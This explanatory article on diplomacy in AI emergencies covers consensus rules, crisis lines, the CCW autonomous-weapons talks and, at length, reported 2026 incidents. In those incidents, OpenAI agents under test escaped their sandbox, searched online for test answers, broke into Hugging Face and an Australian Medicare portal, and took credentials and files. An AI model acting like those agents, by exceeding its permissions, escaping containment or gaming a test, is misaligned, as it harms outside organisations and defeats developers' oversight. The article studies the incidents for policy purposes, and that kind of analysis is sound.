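# Consensus forums and backchannel diplomacy in fast-moving AI emergencies

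## How consensus forums, crisis lines and backchannels work

Many of the international bodies that discuss artificial intelligence (AI) work by consensus, which means they adopt a text without a vote and only if no participating state formally objects. One government can therefore block a decision. Governments that need to reach each other quickly use other means, such as a crisis line (an official, pre-arranged link between named offices for urgent messages) or a backchannel (a confidential link that either side can deny, outside normal diplomatic procedure). Both matter in an AI emergency, in which an AI system causes or drives an event that threatens serious harm across borders and requires decisions within hours or days.

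### What counts as an emergency

Governments share no definition of an AI emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London institute Chatham House, sorts possible emergencies by origin. Someone may deliberately misuse AI, for instance to engineer a pathogen. A system may malfunction, as when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target. Or so many banks and hospitals may come to depend on a few AI providers that a single failure brings them all down at once.

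It may also be unclear for some time whether AI is involved. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* proposes a definition that covers events where people only suspect AI, because forensic proof takes longer than the first critical hours. That seems right. The definition also requires harm beyond any single country's capacity to respond, which is more doubtful, because a rich country might cope with an attack alone and still badly need to hear from the government on whose territory the system is running.

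A definition has little effect until somebody turns it into a trigger, an agreed condition that obliges or entitles a government to warn others or start a response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria that sort an incident into one of three outcomes: "escalate" (it needs international coordination), "alert" (other countries should know or may need help) or "discard". AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system all go straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been harmed.

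Existing law mostly applies only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, as treating stolen weights as a critical safety incident only once death, injury or property damage follows. When they applied their own criteria to ten incidents, a state's AI-assisted espionage campaign escalated immediately, while a case of military AI targeting was classed as "discard" because existing rules exempt military uses. This was a desk exercise with no government taking part, but the problem with timing doesn't depend on its results. A trigger that requires confirmed harm will fire late in an event that lasts only hours. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that companies' published safety frameworks set no clear threshold for an emergency response to such incidents.

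### The steps of a response

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps and acts on other computers with little human intervention. Suppose one escapes from a test at a company in one country and starts to disable hospital networks in another. Somebody then has to do six things.

1. **Detect.** The hospitals see an outage and the company may see odd traffic. Neither sees the whole event.
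2. **Attribute.** Investigators establish which system, company or state caused it. The hospitals' government may well suspect a hostile state before it suspects a runaway test.
3. **Decide who has authority.** A health ministry, a cyber agency and a head of government could each claim the case, and perhaps only one of them can order a company to shut something down.
4. **Tell others.** One government sends another a notification, a message that an incident has happened or is under way.
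5. **Act.** The company cuts off the agent, the hospitals disconnect, and other countries block the same route.
6. **Stand down.** The governments agree that the event is over and lift the emergency measures, including any military alert.

These steps don't have to happen in a strict order. Attribution in particular can take longer than all the others, and a government that waits for it before sending a notification may warn others too late. National schemes divide the work differently. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime (2025)* proposes that companies decide beforehand what counts as an incident and report any promptly to a government agency, which then coordinates containment. Chinese law has four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a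 Chinese standards committee has adopted the same phases for AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives a good reason to plan in steps like these, arguing that governments can work out which response capabilities they need across many possible futures but cannot accurately assess and compare the risks.

These schemes are national, but the hard part of the hospital case involves two countries. When the chatbot Grok produced sexualised deepfakes, major jurisdictions responded within days, but Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that each followed its own timetable and law and that none could act for the others. It concludes that, outside established categories such as cybercrime, there are no diplomatic channels for a rapid joint response to AI harms.

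### Consensus, unanimity, majority and veto

Under consensus, the chair announces that the meeting appears to wish to adopt the text, and it passes if no delegation objects. This differs from unanimity, which UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, describes as a vote in which nobody votes against. A state can dislike a text, put its reservations on record and still let it through. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on cybersecurity, over references to gender and the UN's development goals, but did not block the report. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who work in the UN's disarmament office, cite this in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* as one example of a growing habit. They worry that it lets states pick the parts of an agreement they like.

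Majority voting does not require such tolerance. In UN General Assembly committees, a text passes if more states vote for it than against it, and abstentions do not count.

Strictly speaking, the veto is the power of each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it. Diplomats also complain of a "de facto veto" in consensus bodies, where any member, however small, can block a decision. Members can often use this power on procedural matters such as the agenda, which the Security Council veto does not cover.

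The effect of an objection depends on the body's rules. In most UN organs, consensus is a custom and members keep the right to vote. UNCITRAL cites legal opinions that the organ must hold a vote if even one member demands it, whatever the majority prefers. The text may then pass despite the objection. Where the rules allow only consensus, an objection blocks adoption. Adopting a text by consensus does not change its legal force, so a recommendation remains a recommendation.

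States disagree even about whether an objection prevents consensus. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* describes the 2010 Cancún climate conference, where the Mexican foreign minister, who was chairing, overruled Bolivia's objection and declared consensus to loud applause. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected at a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Mexico and several other states argued that overwhelming support was enough for consensus. Russia called this a manipulation, and the conference president ruled that there was no consensus. Bolivia's objection seems to have carried less weight than Russia's.

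The treaty's supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013, five days after the conference closed. The Arms Control Association's *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote* reports a vote of 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. So states can get around a blocked forum within days if they already have a text, as they did here after two rounds of negotiation. In an emergency they probably would not have one, which is why Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance and keep them until a crisis creates the will to adopt them.

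### The main forums

The bodies that discuss AI differ in their rules and even more in how often they meet. The CCW in the table is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

| Forum | Decision rule | Members | Meeting rhythm | Legal force of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus | 128 states | Yearly meetings, expert sessions between them, a review conference every five years | A protocol binds the states that join it; reports bind nobody |
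| UN Security Council | Nine votes out of 15, with no veto | Five permanent and ten elected states | At any time, at short notice | Decisions bind all UN members |
| UN General Assembly | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions; often no vote in practice | 193 states | Yearly session from September, with special sessions possible | Recommendations to states |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion | UN member states, with companies, researchers and civic groups | Yearly since July 2026 | None |
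| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Experts write a report | 40 people serving in a personal capacity for three years | Yearly report | None |
| AI summits | Each government chooses whether to sign a declaration | Governments and others whom the host invites | Roughly yearly since 2023 | None; a political commitment |

A summit declaration can go ahead even if some governments refuse to sign it. When the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the one in Paris in February 2025, the other governments signed without them, though the declaration carried less weight.

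The General Assembly set up the Dialogue and the panel together in August 2025, and expectations of both are modest. Diplomats at a February 2026 meeting, summarised in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), looked to the Dialogue for shared understanding and trust but did not expect final answers soon. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, doubts that bodies built to reach consensus can respond in time to an unforeseen AI event, and adds that the UN could not enforce a response if the United States or China stayed out.

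The table supports the criticism about timing. Only the Security Council can both meet within hours and bind every state, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

### Why states choose consensus, and what it costs

States regard security as too important to be decided by other states' votes. Ebo and Prizeman report that many governments see consensus as the source of a disarmament agreement's legitimacy, and that the rule has helped bring militarily significant states into the CCW. Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons instead chose a procedure that allowed voting, and adopted the treaty in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. No state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and the treaty does not bind any of them.

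Consensus helps whichever states expect to lose a vote. It is usually defended as protection for weak states, and it does force negotiators to deal with a small delegation's objections when they might otherwise ignore them. But at the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s, as DIPublico notes, the larger states wanted consensus because developing countries held a majority. In AI, the state that benefits could be a small one without an AI industry or, just as easily, one of the two that lead the field.

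Delay is the most visible drawback of consensus. The Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Texts also grow weaker as drafters remove whatever anyone objects to. Wilkinson and colleagues repeat this criticism of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue and the panel. States can also raise procedural objections to avoid arguing about substance. In November 2026, procedural disputes kept the CCW's review conference from examining how states carry out the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

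Outsiders may also underestimate the opposition to a text, because when one government objects openly, others that oppose the text can stay silent.

Rosert (2021) recommended that the CCW adopt majority voting. Ebo and Prizeman suggest the milder step of keeping consensus for substantive decisions but not procedural ones, or requiring it only for commitments that states must carry out at home. This looks more promising because it would remove much of the obstruction without giving powerful states a reason to leave.

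Even when slow talks fail to produce a treaty, diplomats can later reuse wording that passed by consensus. They treat it as "agreed language" that does not need to be negotiated again, although governments sometimes disown it. Talks also let governments signal, through statements or acts, what they intend or will not accept. Wilkinson and colleagues think consensus settings will probably be too slow for an emergency response, but expect people on faster channels to draw on the common terms and "red lines" that such settings produce. Few such terms exist for AI so far. The diplomats who met in February 2026 named the lack of shared definitions of "harm" and of safety thresholds as a major gap.

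### Channels between governments

Chatham House uses "back-channel" broadly enough to include the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It is better to distinguish hotlines from back-channels, because they differ in what a message commits the sender to.

On a crisis line, a named office in one government speaks officially to a named office in another. The recipient knows who is speaking, and the sender cannot easily disown the message. But the line only works if the other side answers. On a backchannel, the speaker may be an aide, an intelligence officer or a friend of the leader. Such a person can offer a concession that would be humiliating in public, and if the other side refuses, the government can deny having done so. The same deniability makes it hard for the recipient to know whether the messenger speaks for the government, so governments often confirm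 a private message through a second route.

An intermediary is a third state, an official or a private person that carries messages between two sides that do not speak directly. Intermediaries may only pass on what they hear. Either side can claim that an intermediary garbled a message, which does sometimes happen.

Diplomats also number their talks by who is in the room:

- **Track 1** is talks between officials, who speak for their governments and can commit them within their instructions. The talks may be confidential, but a government cannot plausibly call them private.
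- **Track 1.5** mixes officials with private experts. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity, so they can test an idea and their government can disown it.
- **Track 2** is talks between private experts only. They commit nobody, and a government has nothing to deny. Their influence depends on whether the participants can get a hearing at home.

These categories overlap. A backchannel can grow out of a Track 2 friendship, and technical specialists at two national cyber agencies may routinely exchange warnings while their foreign ministries are barely speaking. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building both diplomatic backchannels and expert networks for AI. They base this on the Cold War hotline and on experience in cybersecurity, where both sides had a fair idea of what a missile or a computer worm was. Two governments discussing a runaway AI agent might lack that shared understanding.

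Four questions help compare emergencies. How long after someone first noticed the trouble did another government learn of it? Who had authority to speak for each side, and who had authority to act, which in an AI emergency may be a company? What exact words did the parties use, in public and in private? What changed as a result? For example, did anyone shut down a system, pull back a force or adopt a rule when they otherwise would not have? The last question is the hardest to answer because a crisis that ends quietly might have done so without any message.

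## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: who was told, and when

Two break-ins in mid-2026 show fairly precisely how long a warning can take. In both, AI agents being trained or tested by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered other organizations' computers without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. One break-in was at Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, and the other was at an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

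### Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could exploit security flaws. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet, where they searched for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and copied private code.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without outside help and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model powered the agents, but suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both guesses seem to assume a human attacker, and both were wrong. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement.

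OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about odd activity in the company's research systems, and staff at first saw no link with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. OpenAI told Hugging Face that it was responsible the same day, and told the public on 21 July.

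The attack lasted about three days, and establishing whose agents had carried it out took another seven. By then each company held part of the evidence. The companies had been in contact since 17 July, but nobody had compared the two investigations.

This delay mattered because Hugging Face could block the agents on its own servers, but only OpenAI could shut them down. On 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, OpenAI was still running the same kind of test, and agents gained further control over its systems. The company stopped the test after the alert. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

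Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent in a test reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to the same test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

On 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, OpenAI published its technical report, and the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the Medicare break-in in June, which OpenAI, but not Australia, already knew about by then.

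### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer it from published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent had just failed to get non-public data from another health agency when it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

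OpenAI discovered the incident only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review older training and test runs. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September.

The tabled documents show that this notice went to an inbox where members of the public could report cybersecurity problems. News outlets reported that it went to a general email address, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* calls it "a generic inbox". Those descriptions are mostly right, but the message did reach the agency's security staff. They checked the inbox only once a day and found the email at 2.12 pm on 11 September, about 35 hours after it arrived.

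OpenAI had in effect reported the break-in the way an outsider would normally report a flaw in someone's website. In *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, TechRadar reasonably finds this odd for a company reporting what its own model had done. OpenAI did explain in the email that its model had got in, but it opened with a notice of "a security vulnerability", recommended that the agency investigate, and offered a briefing.

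A weekend passed before Services Australia staff began to check whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a secondhand account that relies on the *Guardian*, adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered them twelve days before. It also reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and that Marles said Altman did not bring the matter up. Altman may not have known about it.

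After speaking to Altman, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 24 September, Australian time, the day Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Albanese as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was "unacceptable". The tabled messages show that government staff had also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

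OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". He agreed that they should have gone to ministers directly.

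The first part of this explanation is weak. In July, OpenAI (2026) had published what it called preliminary findings about Hugging Face one day after discovering its own role, so it already knew how to share partial information. The notice was also inaccurate despite the wait. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's statement eighteen days later, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

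### Where the time went

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim notices | Within days | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI finds that its agents did it | 20 July, 9 days after the start | By 12 August, 55 days after access |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, 29 days later |
| Prime minister's office hears | Does not apply | 19 September, 9 days later |
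| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

For Medicare, the time from access to notice is usually given as 84 days, counted from an American date to an Australian one. In a single time zone, it was just under 83 days. Detection took the longest, at 55 days. The gap between discovery and disclosure, which TechRadar calls the most significant delay, was about half as long, but people at OpenAI could have cut it to a day by sending the email sooner. The nine-day delay inside the Australian government was also avoidable.

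In the Hugging Face case, attribution took the most time, and notification followed within hours of it. Differences between the victims probably explain much of the contrast with the Services Australia case. Hugging Face had caught the intruder and published an account of it, and its security team was already in contact with OpenAI's. Services Australia had not detected the intrusion, so OpenAI was under no outside pressure to report it.

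These intervals come from cases in which the harm stayed contained. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The Australian portal held aggregate statistics, and News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that officials said it was separate from the systems handling individual claims. Officials could safely leave the email over a weekend. If hospital systems had been failing, they would surely have moved faster, though perhaps against the wrong suspect. Australia and the United States are also close allies. The two cases therefore cannot show how governments behave while damage is spreading, especially governments that distrust each other.

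### A company knew first

No government discovered either break-in. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI worked out the cause. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

This is likely to be the normal pattern when an agent escapes from a developer's own systems, because the developer has the records of what the agent did. By October OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review reaches back to November 2025. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents. Its competitor Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched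 hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, a claim Australia has no obvious way to check.

A channel between governments, such as the one the United States and China have announced for AI incidents, can therefore carry a warning only after a company has given one to a government. The warning that Australia acted on came directly from OpenAI. If Washington and Canberra had had a crisis line for AI in August, it would have been no use until OpenAI told the US government.

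No rule specified which office in Canberra OpenAI should contact, or how soon, whereas governments have agreed on duties to warn one another in fields such as public health. Kwon described the company as trying to invent "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it. Companies often welcome rules that have not yet been written, but these two have a real interest in clear instructions because the present uncertainty has lost OpenAI a good deal of trust.

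A useful rule would have to name an office that can act at any hour. OpenAI's email reached people who could fix the portal, and they began to do so. They were not responsible for asking whether the same agents had entered other government systems, which a national cyber coordinator would ask first. The agents had entered others, and OpenAI has since acknowledged activity involving several other federal and state bodies, though some of it touched only material that was already public.

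If disclosure were required only after confirmed harm, OpenAI would probably have been free to say nothing about the Medicare incident, in which nobody was hurt. But an agent had entered a foreign government's server and created files there, against its developer's intentions. A government would want to know about that even if the agent had taken only prescription statistics.

### Would an agreed procedure have helped?

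*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) argues that the organisations responsible lacked an agreed procedure. Tomer Simon works at Microsoft Security and comes from crisis informatics, the study of how people use information technology in disasters. Most of the paper is about the agents, which he compares to crowds that improvise new ways to communicate when the usual ones fail. He covers the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined, and an earlier incident that began in May, in which OpenAI agents made around 17,000 edits to a dormant German-language programming wiki. The public learned about the wiki only in September, through Reuters. He does not discuss the Medicare case, so it is a useful test of his argument.

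Simon's evidence is that both incidents became public "unevenly and late" and that OpenAI itself acknowledged that no agreed standard governs such disclosures. OpenAI published a framework on 16 September, but he objects that one company's policy does not bind the others an incident affects. He also points out that OpenAI could redact the outside investigation and that the fullest records remain sealed. Simon proposes a common definition of a reportable incident, a duty to preserve evidence, and fixed terms for letting independent investigators see it. He cites as a precedent his earlier work with Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders, who wrote a joint procedure for using social media in a shared disaster and practised together on a simulated earthquake.

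The argument holds up well for the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in and kept it to itself. Kwon's testimony comes close to describing a missing procedure. The argument also applies to Hugging Face, where a routine for comparing evidence might have joined the two investigations on 17 July instead of 20 July.

It explains much less of the remaining delay. During the first 55 days of the Medicare case, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to disclose, and only better monitoring would have shortened that period. OpenAI did have people on call on 27 June, but they misjudged a genuine warning. Services Australia also had a procedure and followed it, but the procedure was slow because it only required a daily check of the inbox.

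The comparison with earthquakes is also limited because Israeli and Jordanian rescuers had nothing to lose by telling each other where the casualties were, whereas a company that reports its own agent's break-in may be reporting a crime. Australia, for example, is considering whether the Medicare access broke its laws. Companies might therefore follow a consensus standard when an incident is embarrassing but not when it is incriminating. This is an argument for making notification compulsory or for giving some legal protection to companies that report promptly.

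OpenAI has already become faster at notifying those affected, without any common standard. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and that it notifies those affected even before it fully understands an incident. In the week before the hearing, he said, it had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it depends on one company's current policy, and 48 hours could still be too long in an emergency. Anthropic made a looser commitment at the same hearing, to notify the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

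## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2026

Companies and national agencies handled the 2026 break-ins between them, whereas military AI has an international forum. The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, which makes these talks the longest test so far of consensus on military AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In twelve years the talks have produced three results, none of which binds any state: a set of principles, a list of elements for a future agreement and, in November 2026, a mandate to write that agreement.

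### The decisions from 2014 to September 2026

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their reports went to the parties, who created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that the group has met every year since. Despite its name, the group is open to all the parties, and diplomats do most of the talking.

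In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law, which among other things requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, applies fully to autonomous weapons. They also agreed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. None of the principles prohibits a weapon, and states could accept them fairly easily because they mostly restated existing obligations.

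The group then failed to agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, as Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* records. At the conference, most countries wanted to start negotiating new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, but it won little support. The conference agreed only that the group should "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days of meetings in 2022. Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022) describes the resulting report as "hollowed out" and says the first draft had contained many of the elements of a legal response.

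In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a declaration, so the last phrase left open whether the result would be binding. The group had until the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, the year by which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a finished treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that campaigns for a ban, objected in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the parties had settled for the lowest common denominator for three years.

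The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised after each round. One version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a warning that no part of the text has consensus until the whole text does. By March 2026, In den Bosch was telling Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that realistically there would be no treaty by Guterres's deadline. The group did meet its own deadline. Its chair told the conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

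The elements in that report are more specific than the 2019 principles. Under them, states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration and the geographical area of an operation, and make sure where feasible that someone can switch the weapon off. States should also have safeguards against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily. But the group could not agree on which weapons to prohibit. The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, but the final text does not include this ban, even though many states supported it.

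### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026 and ended between 4 and 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. It endorsed the September elements and gave the GGE a new mandate. The most detailed account of the final document is in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group must write an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. It must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing further. Its report is due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028 and must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

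The decision uses the word "develop" ("elaborate", in other accounts) instead of "negotiate", which diplomats take to imply a treaty. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to "negotiate" and that the participants agreed on the substitute, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The new word is vague, and press reports of the decision conflict. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying the *Guardian*, reported that the effort to agree on a negotiating mandate had failed, which is closer to the decision's text.

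The outcome borrowed from several proposals that were on the table.

| Proposal | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
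| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal form is undecided | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The seven that made the formal proposal argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements while negotiating, since another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and can apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, but its request for five years to complete the work makes the argument about speed less persuasive. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians.

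The positions of some other states are harder to establish. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the arms producers that preferred a non-binding agreement, but the same article says European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which may explain why Antena 3 places it on both sides. China, too, was reportedly open to a protocol, although it had abstained on the subject in New York a few weeks earlier.

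Officials and campaigners judged the result differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument "is still open", A News reported. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that "an opportunity has been missed" but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal. ICRC (2021) had similarly described the decisions of the Sixth Review Conference as "missed opportunities". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters, in a story Infocom carried in Greek, that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

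Nakamitsu is right that nothing in the mandate rules out a treaty. But the group must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, including the recommendation on legal form, so any state that kept the word "negotiate" out of the mandate can also block a recommendation that the instrument be binding. The mandate does make some real progress. The group will now draft a whole instrument rather than only elements, and it has two years instead of three, with 20 days of meetings in that time. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties the UN counted in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, though the figure does not show how many.

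### A week without an agenda

The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. On Monday morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Because the agenda also needed consensus, the objection halted the meeting before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Six hours later Thöni was still looking for a solution, and Russia's representative promised him Russia's "full, positive and constructive support".

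For much of the week the delegates could therefore meet only informally and behind closed doors, and the conference cancelled several formal sessions. On Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. On Friday evening the talks ran past their deadline, and the delegates had to give up their hall to technicians preparing the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. An AFP report carried by Head Topics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, describes delegates crowding into a smaller room upstairs, gathering around Russia's representative during a break, and later holding hushed talks on a staircase. A draft from that night proposed launching negotiations on a "framework protocol", but by morning the text no longer included the negotiations or the commitment to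 a protocol.

Russia had used the same method before. In November 2024 it would confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting only if the rules restricted observers. Stop Killer Robots reported that the parties had to continue informally, with the livestream off. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, says that Russian delegates had also tried to obstruct civil society at earlier CCW meetings. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that monitors the talks, explains that the presiding Ugandan diplomat had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be that short. Delegates skipped the general debate and adopted a report that consisted mostly of dates for future meetings.

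These objections slowed the talks in a forum that meets for only a few days a year. They also hid the talks from public view, and the final document of the 2026 conference does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. Campaigners suspect that Russia wanted to avoid open criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. States that wanted to talk could still do so, and the informal sessions produced a mandate. One diplomat told AFP that the week had brought the camps closer together.

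Diplomats disagree about how many states were really blocking progress. The same diplomat said that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Other diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were standing behind Russia. He may well be right, since states that share an objection can stay silent when another state raises it openly.

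### How one objection works

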